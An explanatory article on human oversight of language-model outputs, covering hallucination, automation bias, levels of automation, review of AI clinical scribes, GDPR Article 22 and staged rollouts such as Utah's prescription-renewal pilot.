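# Human oversight of language-model outputs: levels of review, automation bias and responsibility

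## What human oversight of model outputs means

Human oversight of language-model outputs is the work people do to check, approve, monitor or limit what a language model writes. A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise language; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Organisations use them to draft letters, summarise case files, answer customers and write code. Some of what the models write is false, so an organisation that uses one has to decide who reads the output, how closely they read it, and what power they have to stop it.

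A single output often involves two organisations, a provider that supplies the AI system and a deployer that uses it in its own work, as when a shop runs its customer-service chatbot on another company's model. After development and testing, a system is in production once its outputs reach real users or affect real decisions. Whoever checks the outputs at that stage is the reviewer, whether they are a claims clerk, a junior lawyer or a nurse.

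The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research to which more than 100 experts contributed, warns that evaluations before release often fail to predict how a system behaves in the real world (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. This is one reason why review still matters after a system launches.

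### Why text is harder to check than a label

Many older decision programs return a single score or label. A bank's fraud filter, for example, marks a payment as suspicious or not. The bank can later find out which payments were fraudulent and count the filter's mistakes.

A reviewer cannot check a two-hundred-word letter against an answer key, because two good replies to the same customer may hardly share a sentence. Nine of the letter's statements may be right and the tenth, perhaps a date in a subordinate clause, may be wrong. To check the letter properly, the reviewer has to compare each factual statement with the policy or the claim file, which can take about as long as writing the letter. Omissions are harder to catch. If a warning about a deadline is left out, only a reviewer who already knows that it belongs in the letter will notice that it is missing.

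The quality of a model's prose gives reviewers little help in spotting errors. Careless human writers often misspell words or muddle their syntax, but a model's false sentences can be as well formed as its true ones. Bengio and colleagues list users' tendency to trust confident-sounding outputs uncritically among the reasons AI failures raise concerns of their own. The difference between checking labels and checking generated text is still one of degree, since a credit score may take years to prove right or wrong and a programmer can run model-written code against a set of tests in seconds.

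### Hallucination

Hallucination is the usual word for false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. It covers several different faults. The output can contradict its source, as when an email moves a dental appointment to Thursday and the model's summary puts it on Tuesday. It can also get a fact about the world wrong, such as telling a tourist that a museum is open on Mondays when it is closed. Or the model may invent a reference, giving a student who asks for reading on the Corn Laws a plausible title under the name of a real historian who never wrote it. Bengio and colleagues record the same faults in professional work, including legal briefs that cite non-existent precedents.

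Researchers classify these cases using two sets of labels that partly overlap. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucination from faithfulness hallucination. A factuality hallucination conflicts with knowledge of the world or makes factual-looking claims that no real-world evidence can verify. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the user's instructions, the material supplied, or the model's own earlier text. Another survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), calls a contradiction of the source document intrinsic and an addition that the source does not support extrinsic. It notes that such additions are often true.

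The distinction matters when designing a check because comparing a draft with its source catches different errors from comparing it with the facts. If the source is last year's table of premiums, a draft that repeats it faithfully passes the first comparison even though the figures are out of date. The same comparison would fail a draft for adding a correct statement of the law that the source doesn't contain, even though the addition would help the customer. An organisation that tells its reviewers to "check for hallucinations" therefore hasn't told them which comparison to make.

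Not every wrong output is a hallucination in the narrower senses. Bengio and colleagues list failures of basic reasoning, such as arithmetic mistakes, as a separate category, though the distinction makes no practical difference to a customer who receives the wrong sum.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. Unlike hallucination, which is a fault in the output, it is a fault in how people deal with the output. Psychologists were studying it in cockpits and hospitals well before language models existed. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" and name the two errors that result.

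A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong output, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a writer leaves "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it. Both occur with language models. A clerk makes a commission error by approving a letter with the wrong appeal deadline while the right date is open on the other screen. Another clerk makes an omission error by relying on a machine summary of a complaint that leaves out the customer's mention of an injury. People who think of review as proofreading tend to have commission errors in mind. Omission errors deserve as much worry, because much of what language models do at work is select what people will read.

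*Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on the use of language models in infectious-disease consultation, argues that users easily overlook content a model has invented because they defer to automated aids. It predicts that this will lead to commission errors in the clinic, such as a doctor starting antiretroviral treatment too early in a patient with HIV.

Bengio and colleagues find that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. They describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. Annotation differs from reading a letter, but the first finding is of practical use because the designer of a review screen controls how much effort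 a correction takes. The report's explanations are that people prefer mental shortcuts, overlook cues that something is wrong, and believe the system's judgement is better than their own. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result, and there is no general figure that an organisation could apply.

In another study in the same report, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in their text and in their own beliefs. If that holds more widely, a model's draft can change the standards a reviewer uses to judge it.

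Complacency is closely related to automation bias, and many writers treat them as the same thing. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias occurs in decisions that people make with an imperfect aid. A reviewer who answers the phone while the drafts scroll past, and lets one through unread, is complacent. A reviewer who sees that a draft's deadline differs from the one in the file, and goes with the draft anyway, shows automation bias. The remedies also seem to differ, since the first reviewer needs fewer interruptions and the second needs a reason to trust the file.

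The review concludes that the two are manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Omission errors fall within the overlap. An observer cannot tell whether the clerk missed the injury because they trusted the summary or because they lacked time to open the complaint. A decline in skill is easier to distinguish. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. That loss of ability would remain even if the doctors stopped trusting the AI.

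### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group drew up in 2019, name three approaches to oversight that have since become widely used. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each output before it takes effect. A human is on the loop when outputs take effect without approval while a person monitors them and can intervene. A human is in command when people decide whether, where and within what limits to use the system, but do not handle individual outputs.

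Usage of the three terms varies. datacraft's *Human oversight*, a short guide from a Paris data-science group, uses "in the loop" to mean that a human intervenes in every decision. The handbook entry *Human Agency and Oversight* requires only that a human be able to intervene in every decision, which is a much weaker condition because that person may never do so. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) trace the origins of these terms and the ethical assumptions that came with them, and propose replacing them with a new scale of human involvement.

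Attempts to grade human involvement are much older than the use of these phrases in AI policy. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) dealt with remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. An operator on the surface might start a stored routine that unscrewed a nut from a bolt, watch it run, and take back the controls at any moment, which made it hard to say whether the arm was automated. Sheridan recalls in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that people at the time commonly thought of a system as either automated or not, and that he and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter this view. Their scale has ten levels. The table uses the scale's best-known wording and adds a letter-writing system as an illustration.

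| Level | What the computer does | The same level with customer letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | A clerk writes the letter |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives | The clerk picks from all the standard paragraphs |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | The clerk sees three drafts |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The clerk sees one draft and may use, rewrite or ignore it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The draft goes out when the clerk clicks "approve" |
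| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The draft goes out after ten minutes unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The letter goes out and the clerk gets a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The clerk can look the letter up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The clerk hears only of letters that the software selects |
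| 10 | Decides and acts with no human involvement | Nobody at the company sees the letter |

Level 5 is the human in the loop. Levels 6 and 7 correspond roughly to the human on the loop, but the difference between them is large for something as hard to recall as a letter, because the clerk can stop it at level 6 but can only apologise after it is sent at level 7. The human in command is not on the scale because that person chooses which level to use.

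Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it. Sheridan replies that the original report was never meant to provide any. The scale does help people see what they are disagreeing about. According to an air-traffic article on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety site, pilots and controllers had debated for years whether operators should stay "in the loop", when they were really debating which level to choose.

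Human-factors researchers also use "the loop" in a sense that conflicts with the Commission's. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley class accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop performance, along with monitoring and passively processing information. Policy documents count the clerk at level 5 as in the loop, but by this usage the clerk is already outside it, judging work without doing it. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "ironies of automation" start from a similar observation.

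### A level for each function

The weakness of a single scale of automation is that most systems do several things at once. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions and let the level differ for each: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. They intended their model, unlike the 1978 report, as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They thought this choice was important because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

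The split matters for language models because some functions can be highly automated even when a person approves every letter. Suppose a tool fetches the policy, summarises the customer's history, proposes an answer and drafts the reply. If a clerk has to click before the reply goes out, the last function is at level 5. The first two may be at level 7 or higher, because the software has already chosen what the clerk will see. A clerk who checks the draft against the tool's own summary will not catch an error that the draft repeats from the summary.

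A system's level on the scale can depend on who describes it, as the American insurer Allstate shows. Fortune's *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI to make insurance policy* (2025) reported that generative AI helped remove jargon from the 50,000 messages the company sends customers each day and make them more empathetic. InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says*, which drew on an interview with the chief information officer, reported that AI wrote most of these messages and the company's claims agents reviewed them for accuracy, which is level 5. A spokesperson then corrected the account in a statement to Futurism's *Claim Denied*, saying that employees "are responsible for drafting and sending all customer emails" and can choose to use AI tools to improve clarity, which is level 4 at most.

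The chief executive's description fits either version. Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025) reports him saying that the company's 15,000 service agents use AI to craft claims emails, and that it therefore needs fewer new hires. All these accounts keep a person between the model and the customer, but they disagree about who the author is, which matters when a letter turns out to be wrong. In the four-function model, polishing a letter's language belongs to the last function, which a company can automate heavily while people alone decide the claims.

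### An imaginary insurer

In a hypothetical example, an insurer's model drafts 10,000 customer replies a day, and 2% of them are materially wrong, meaning that the error could change what the customer does or receives. A reply might give the wrong deadline for an appeal, or tell a family that their policy covers flood damage when it does not. Clumsy phrasing does not count. The figures are invented because error rates are seldom known in real cases, and a real insurer would have to measure its own. Nobody at the insurer can tell in advance which replies are wrong.

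This insurer could have a reviewer read every draft. The benefit would depend on the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. That rate may fall over the day because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention after repeated requests for approval. The insurer could instead let the replies go out and use sampling review, in which someone reads a random share of them to estimate the error rate. Managers would learn how well the system performs, but most errors would still reach customers. The insurer could also use a machine judge, a model that scores, accepts or rejects another model's output, or combine all three methods and adjust the mix as it learns more.

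Views on the right mixture of oversight fall into four broad camps. Some people hold that a person should approve every output before it takes effect. Others would start with close review and loosen it as evidence of the system's reliability accumulates. A third group would give most of the checking to machines, because people cannot read as fast as models write. Sceptics of the whole arrangement argue that human oversight often gives false assurance, because reviewers approve outputs containing errors they cannot catch.

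Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about how often outputs are wrong, whether a reader can tell, how many of the errors reviewers catch, and whether training or better design would help them catch more. Cognitive forcing, for example, makes reviewers think first by having them record their own answer before they see the model's. The rest of the disagreement is about whether the person who signed, the deployer or the provider should answer for an error that gets through.

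## The view that a person should approve every output

Many people who want a human in the loop expect most drafts to be fine but still want a person to read every one.

Clinicians who use ambient scribes, tools that record a consultation and use a language model to draft the clinical note, often hold this view. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), a study of one medical group, clinicians considered the tool safe as long as someone checked each note before submission.

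One reason to have a person approve every output is that the reviewer has information the model lacks. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at a Californian health system about the drafts they correct. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Another included a conversation about someone else's chemotherapy orders, which a nurse had come into the room to ask about. The clinicians could recognize these errors because they had been present, while a reviewer who had not been there might have approved both notes.

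This advantage shrinks when the reviewer and the model have the same information. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians written case descriptions to diagnose. The physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% with an AI system when they went first, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used it. The written cases contained all the relevant information, so the trial did not test what a doctor learns from seeing a patient in person. It suggests that a reviewer who sees only what the model saw has a weaker claim to know better than the model.

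Another reason for approving every output is that rare errors could do serious harm. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, one draft included the irrelevant but harmless detail that a patient could use a computer. Another included an instruction for a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had never proposed. Nobody can tell beforehand which drafts contain serious errors, so holders of this view would read them all.

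Approval also shows who is responsible for the output. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* suggests ending a letter with a line saying that a named role, the clinician or care worker, has checked it and is responsible for its contents. A patient who finds a mistake then knows whom to ask, just as a court knows which lawyer signed a filing. Signing also gives the signer a reason to read the letter, though it doesn't guarantee that the letter is accurate.

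### From the recording to the record

The approval of a clinical note starts before the note is written. NHS England expects clinicians to tell patients at the start of a session that an AI scribe is in use, and patients can refuse it. Clinicians can also leave it off for a sensitive conversation. They cannot check how much the microphone misses. An audio recording doesn't capture a patient pointing to a sore elbow, so some of the clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed describe aloud what they see, including which arm has the rash.

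Interpreting errors are harder for a reviewer to catch. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits containing 20 interpreting errors, and the scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into their notes. Of the ten errors in which the interpreter misrendered the patient's words, one scribe carried over eight and the other all ten. A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language can't catch such an error by careful reading, because the note matches what the clinician heard.

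Next, the software transcribes the audio and the model writes a draft from the transcript. The clinician sees none of this, and some of the clinicians interviewed were unsure whether the tool had used anything besides the conversation. Only some products let clinicians go back to the transcript, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises buyers to find out whether a product does. Without a transcript, a clinician has to check the draft largely from memory.

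Some errors are obvious on reading. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that the stomach drug pantoprazole came out as "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". Other errors look reasonable. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a note in which Cetraben, a skin cream, had become cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. A clinician who remembers the prescription can catch that error, since the wrong word is at least on the screen.

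Omissions leave no such cue, so if an allergy is missing from the note, the clinician has to remember that it came up. The US health-research agency AHRQ points out that people remember what they write better than what they read, so clinicians who use scribes may remember less about their patients. The tool may therefore weaken the memory that the check depends on. This makes timing important, since a GP who leaves twelve notes until the evening has to recall twelve conversations. NHS England wants a check every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful.

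Software does not yet fill this gap. Fox and colleagues report that machine judges in a companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at recognising notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when content was missing. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Fox and colleagues recommend that human signers check five things closely: allergies and medication, examination findings, the patient's name and sex, the diagnosis the clinician gave aloud, and plans that the note records as already carried out. One note, for example, recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it.

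Clinicians who review AI-drafted notes sometimes correct the medical content as well as the wording. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with finished versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Of 713 edits, 40% concerned tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, with some edits falling into more than one category. One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. Another changed "due to" to "likely due to", restoring a doubt that was missing from the draft. But the sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, and the researchers compared drafts with final notes, so the study cannot show which errors the clinicians missed.

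Once a clinician has signed the summary as accurate, NHS England allows the organisation to delete the recording and the transcript, unless the organisation needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but it also prevents anyone from later comparing the summary with what was said. An organisation that wants to know how well its clinicians review summaries therefore has to keep some recordings.

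After that, the note enters the patient's record, where other clinicians will rely on it. Two of the three AI scribes that Fox and colleagues tested recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. A doctor who later read such a note would reasonably assume that someone had examined the patient.

In Great Britain, review by a clinician also affects whether a scribe counts as a medical device. Under *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the medicines regulator, the MHRA, a scribe is not a medical device if it only summarises a conversation for a clinician to review before saving. It is a medical device if it saves its own notes, decides which tests are needed and orders them without review. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports dismay among doctors, who object that the guidance relies on them to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained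 to assess.

### How often the drafts are wrong

In the UC Davis pilot, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 volunteer physicians to rate drafts from their own clinics in July and August 2024. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% misused something that had come up in the visit. In 5.3% of drafts, the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if it stayed in. If that share held for all 7,545 notes in the pilot, about 400 would have contained such an error. The physicians were early adopters judging from memory, and they may have overlooked omissions for the same reason any signer would.

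Fox and colleagues avoided the memory problem by working from transcripts. They ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, two models from different companies tried to refute each one, and a third decided when those two disagreed. At least one error remained unrefuted in 31.3% of notes. Clinicians checked samples of these errors in two sessions and confirmed 20 of 21 in one and 12 of 12 in the other. The share of notes with errors was probably inflated because the scribes had no patient record to consult. It falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded.

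The share of notes flagged depends heavily on how strictly the checker defines an error. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict procedure flagged 27.8%. When the researchers told one of the same models to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it flagged 96.5%. If a supplier tells a hospital that one note in three contains an error, the hospital should ask what counted as an error.

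It should also ask whether the supplier's error rate is per fact or per note. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that a scribe with a camera got 2% of 2,160 data points wrong in simulated medication histories. That rate is compatible with errors in a third of notes. If a note contains 20 facts and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 33% of notes will contain an error.

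Clinicians also make mistakes in their own notes, so these rates do not show that AI scribes made records worse. The best comparison so far favours the clinicians. UW Medicine (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five standardised visits. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. However, the study covered only five visits and compared unreviewed drafts with human notes. People who think a person should approve every output would expect reviewed drafts to do better.

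### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Another argument for human approval is that a person whose loan or job is at stake is owed a decision by another person, even if a machine would be right more often. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a version of this idea. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

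The barristers' chambers Cloisters notes that the word "solely" had long worried lawyers. A company might try to avoid the rule by paying somebody to click "approve". The EU Court of Justice addressed a related tactic in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency to explain her score, it described its method in broad terms, withheld the details as trade secrets, and argued that its clients made the decisions.

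The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because the agency would have no duty to explain its logic and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

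So the matter depended on how much the score determined the outcome, even though a bank employee was present at the end of the process. Frequent agreement alone doesn't show that review is nominal, because a clinician with an excellent scribe will rightly approve most drafts. A better test is whether the reviewer looks at evidence besides the output, understands it well enough to disagree, and can change the result. An employee who sees a score but not the reasons for it fails the first part of this test.

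Article 22 of the GDPR does not require a person to approve every output. It covers significant decisions about individuals, so it would apply to an insurer's automated refusal of a claim but probably not to software that edits the refusal letter. It also permits fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person affected can demand human intervention afterwards, so a human has to review only the decisions that people challenge.

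### What approval asks of an organisation

The main drawback of approving every output is the reading time. If the imaginary insurer's reviewers need three minutes for each of its 10,000 daily replies, they must read for 500 hours a day, which would take more than 80 people reading for six hours each. With 2% of replies wrong, that is two and a half hours per wrong reply, or five hours per error caught if reviewers catch only half. This may be too much time to spend on a misquoted office address, but it is little if the error would have made a family lose its flood claim. At three minutes a note, the UC Davis figures imply just under an hour of reading for each draft with a potentially serious error, provided the physician catches them all.

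Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. A clinician can discard a draft and write the note again, but a clerk with an hourly target for approvals may be able to refuse only in theory. Reviewers need the transcript or claim file itself as evidence, not the model's summary of it. NHS England and the regulator wrote to health-service leaders in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), asking boards to ensure that users approve scribe output before anyone relies on it for patient care. They also asked for staff training, clear accountability and attention to automation bias.

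Many people who favour human approval would not require it for every output. *The doctor's blind spot*, in the newsletter mlib, describes Axenya, a Brazilian health-technology company that sends routine alerts and educational messages automatically. A clinician reviews its AI-written advice on keeping to a therapy before the patient sees it, and people make the diagnoses themselves. It is hard to decide which outputs need approval without reading them first, since a routine reminder can name the wrong drug.

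One objection to this view is that nobody can read everything. Its supporters reply that an organisation should then have the model write only as many drafts as its reviewers can read, or not use it at all. Clinicians already do something similar when they use an AI scribe only for the sections of a note they trust it with. SSLMCs, a body that advises GP practices in England, tells them not to adopt scribes unless the products demonstrably meet NHS standards, and to have a clinician confirm every output.

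The reply is consistent, but it has drawbacks. A clinic that switches off its scribe goes back to typing, and the cardiologists who encountered the "plant care" error also reported spending about 30% less time on documentation per visit. An insurer that sends fewer replies may leave customers waiting for an answer they need. The case for refusing to deploy is therefore strongest where people can still do the work themselves and a single error can do lasting harm. This case also assumes that reviewers would catch enough errors to justify the wait.

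## The view that review should loosen as evidence accumulates

Many people who want a person to read every output of a new system see no reason to continue this for years if reviewers find very few errors. They see close review partly as a way to find out how reliable the system is. Once reviewers know, the organisation can have them focus on the outputs where errors are most likely or would do the most harm.

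Aalto University's *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, a course page on building systems with language models, suggests deciding how much supervision a step needs by asking how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether the task calls for professional judgement or accountability, and whether the result affects somebody's rights, safety or opportunities. According to the page, no rule requires that people approve every low-risk output or that automation expand until people are no longer involved in the work.

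The page also distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which keeps authority with a person. A good record is a stronger reason to reduce review than to give up approval, which some people want to keep however accurate the software is.

### Four stages

The table shows how the imaginary insurer could release its letter-writing system in stages.

| Stage | What people do | What the insurer must show before moving on |
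|---|---|---|
| Development | Claims handlers read every draft the model writes for past cases, and classify each error by type and severity | Serious errors are below a limit fixed in advance, and new kinds have stopped appearing |
| Shadow running | Clerks answer the day's letters themselves, while the model drafts replies that nobody sends | The drafts contain no more serious errors than the clerks' own letters |
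| Limited release | Clerks approve every draft, for one kind of letter only | Clerks seldom have to correct a material error, and a second reader finds few that they missed |
| Sampling | Most letters go out unread; reviewers read a random share, plus any letter that the software escalates to them | The error rate stays below the limit, or full approval returns |

The insurer should set the maximum acceptable error rate before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent a year on a product will be tempted to accept whatever rate it reaches.

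Shadow running is expensive because the clerks still do all their usual work and the tool saves no time. But the insurer gets a comparison largely free of automation bias, since the clerks commit to an answer before they see the model's. It also learns how often its clerks are wrong. If 3% of their letters contain a material error, a model with a 2% rate is already more accurate than they are.

During limited release, a low override rate, meaning that people seldom reject or change what the system proposes, may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but an organisation that wanted to loosen review would cite it as evidence of reliability. The warning about rubber-stamping comes from IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator on AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as updating a database as well as writing text.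 It recommends tracking both the override rate and the time people take over each case. A second reader can help tell rubber-stamping from reliability by checking some of the approved letters against the claim file without knowing who approved them.

A system's good record can also make reviewers less careful. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the responsible ministry, MDDI, links automation bias to a system's reliable past performance. On that account, clerks who have approved thousands of good drafts are likely to read the next one less closely. People who favour staged review can therefore argue that reading 500 letters carefully is more useful than reading 10,000 while tired.

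### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying a staged release in medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not issue new prescriptions, handle controlled drugs or change a treatment.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) sets out three phases of review. In phase one, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the software has issued it. In phase three, clinicians check a random sample. Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before leaving phase one. The move to phase two is a large change because a clinician who finds a mistake after the renewal has been issued may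 be too late to stop the patient from collecting the drug.

Accounts of the thresholds differ. Fortune (2026) reported that a doctor would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and that 10% of later renewals would be checked. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes review of the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The difference matters because the pilot covers 191 drugs, so a threshold of 250 patients for the whole list would average little more than one patient per drug.

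The results from the first five months look good, with some reservations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. On this account, the second physician saw only cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the agreement figure. The physicians also worked with Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review.

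Physicians thought the software had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated to them for clinical reasons. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That change would weaken the evidence already collected, because the 91% agreement rate does not cover the extra renewals, which the software would previously have escalated.

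After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents, and the disagreements between software and physicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase one. A record with prescription renewals does not carry over to diagnosing a rash. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that when Utah authorised an AI system in October 2026 to write first prescriptions for acne, it again required doctors to review every case.

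The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the renewal pilot. It argued that patients who keep refilling a prescription without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The agreement figures cannot settle this objection, because the reviewing physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. A doctor who sees the patient might notice something the software's questions don't cover.

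### What tightens in production

As people read fewer individual outputs, other controls have to become stricter. In development, a wrong letter wastes a tester's time, and a developer can rewrite the model's instructions ten times in an afternoon. Once letters reach customers, one rewrite could put a wrong deadline into thousands of them before anybody notices. The inputs also change. A winter of floods brings claims unlike the test cases, and customers ask about things no tester thought of.

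The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) asks public bodies for meaningful human control "at the right stages". People must validate high-risk decisions that AI influences. Nobody can review a chatbot's reply before the user sees it, so departments should instead test the product fully before launch, check the live tool regularly, and let users report problems in a way that prompts a human review. They should also monitor for drift, a decline in performance as conditions move away from those the system was built for.

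User reports are a weak substitute for review, since people who ask a chatbot about a benefit usually don't know the rules and may miss a wrong answer. The playbook warns that a chatbot giving advice on a government website would be prone to hallucination and could mislead someone about a service or a point of law. Regular expert reading of real conversations therefore has to be the main check. The playbook also says that where a service affects a person's legal status or rights, AI may only support a decision that a human makes, and this holds however good the evidence is.

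IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything an agent does "becomes impractical at scale". It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones and behaviour outside the normal pattern. It lists sending communications as an example of an irreversible action. Under a strict reading, the insurer's letters would always need approval. Under a looser reading, a letter would count as reversible if a correction could undo the mistake, which is possible for a misquoted office address but not for an appeal deadline that has already passed.

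An organisation can also limit the harm by controlling who uses the system and what the system can access. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave AI coding assistants only to its own employees, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to developers in other agencies and then to contractors, after fixing problems the first group ran into.

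IMDA lists events that should trigger a fresh review, including a model update, a change to the system's tools, a shift in the subject matter or the business, a fall in performance, and new legal requirements. Small edits to the instructions may need only a light check, while a new model or greater autonomy may need a full one. Model updates are hard for a deployer to plan for because the provider may choose the date. The insurer's good record comes from the old model, so after an update the insurer should rerun its development cases, perhaps with automated release tests, and return to full approval until the new model has also built up a record.

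Complaints are another reason to return to the previous stage of review, although they come late and some errors never lead to one. A customer who is wrongly told that their policy excludes flood damage may believe it. When a customer does complain, the insurer should correct that letter and check similar letters for the same error.

One organisation can be at several stages at once. IMDA describes the case of Dayos, a software company that scored every type of internal IT request for severity, reversibility and whether human review was realistic. For 60% of requests, such as password resets, its agent acts once the requesting employee confirms, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of cases biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, though Dayos plans to reconsider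 some of them as safeguards improve.

### How many outputs to read

If the insurer's reviewers read 300 randomly chosen letters and find no errors, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This is because, if the true error rate is p, the chance of 300 correct letters in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The commonly used rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean outputs. For 250 clean renewals in Utah, the limit would be 1.2%, and an error rate just under it would mean almost 240 wrong renewals in 20,000.

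If 10 of the 500 sampled letters are wrong, the insurer can estimate an error rate of 2%, with a 95% margin of roughly 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 500), or 1.2 percentage points either way. For an insurer sending 10,000 letters a day, that is roughly 80 to 320 wrong letters daily. Halving the margin requires a sample four times as large. The total number of letters hardly affects the margin, so a sample of 500 would give about the same precision for a company that sends a million.

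Reading a sample of 500 letters at three minutes each takes 25 hours, compared with 500 hours for the full 10,000. But if 200 letters are wrong that day, only about 10 of them will be in the sample, and the other 190 will reach customers.

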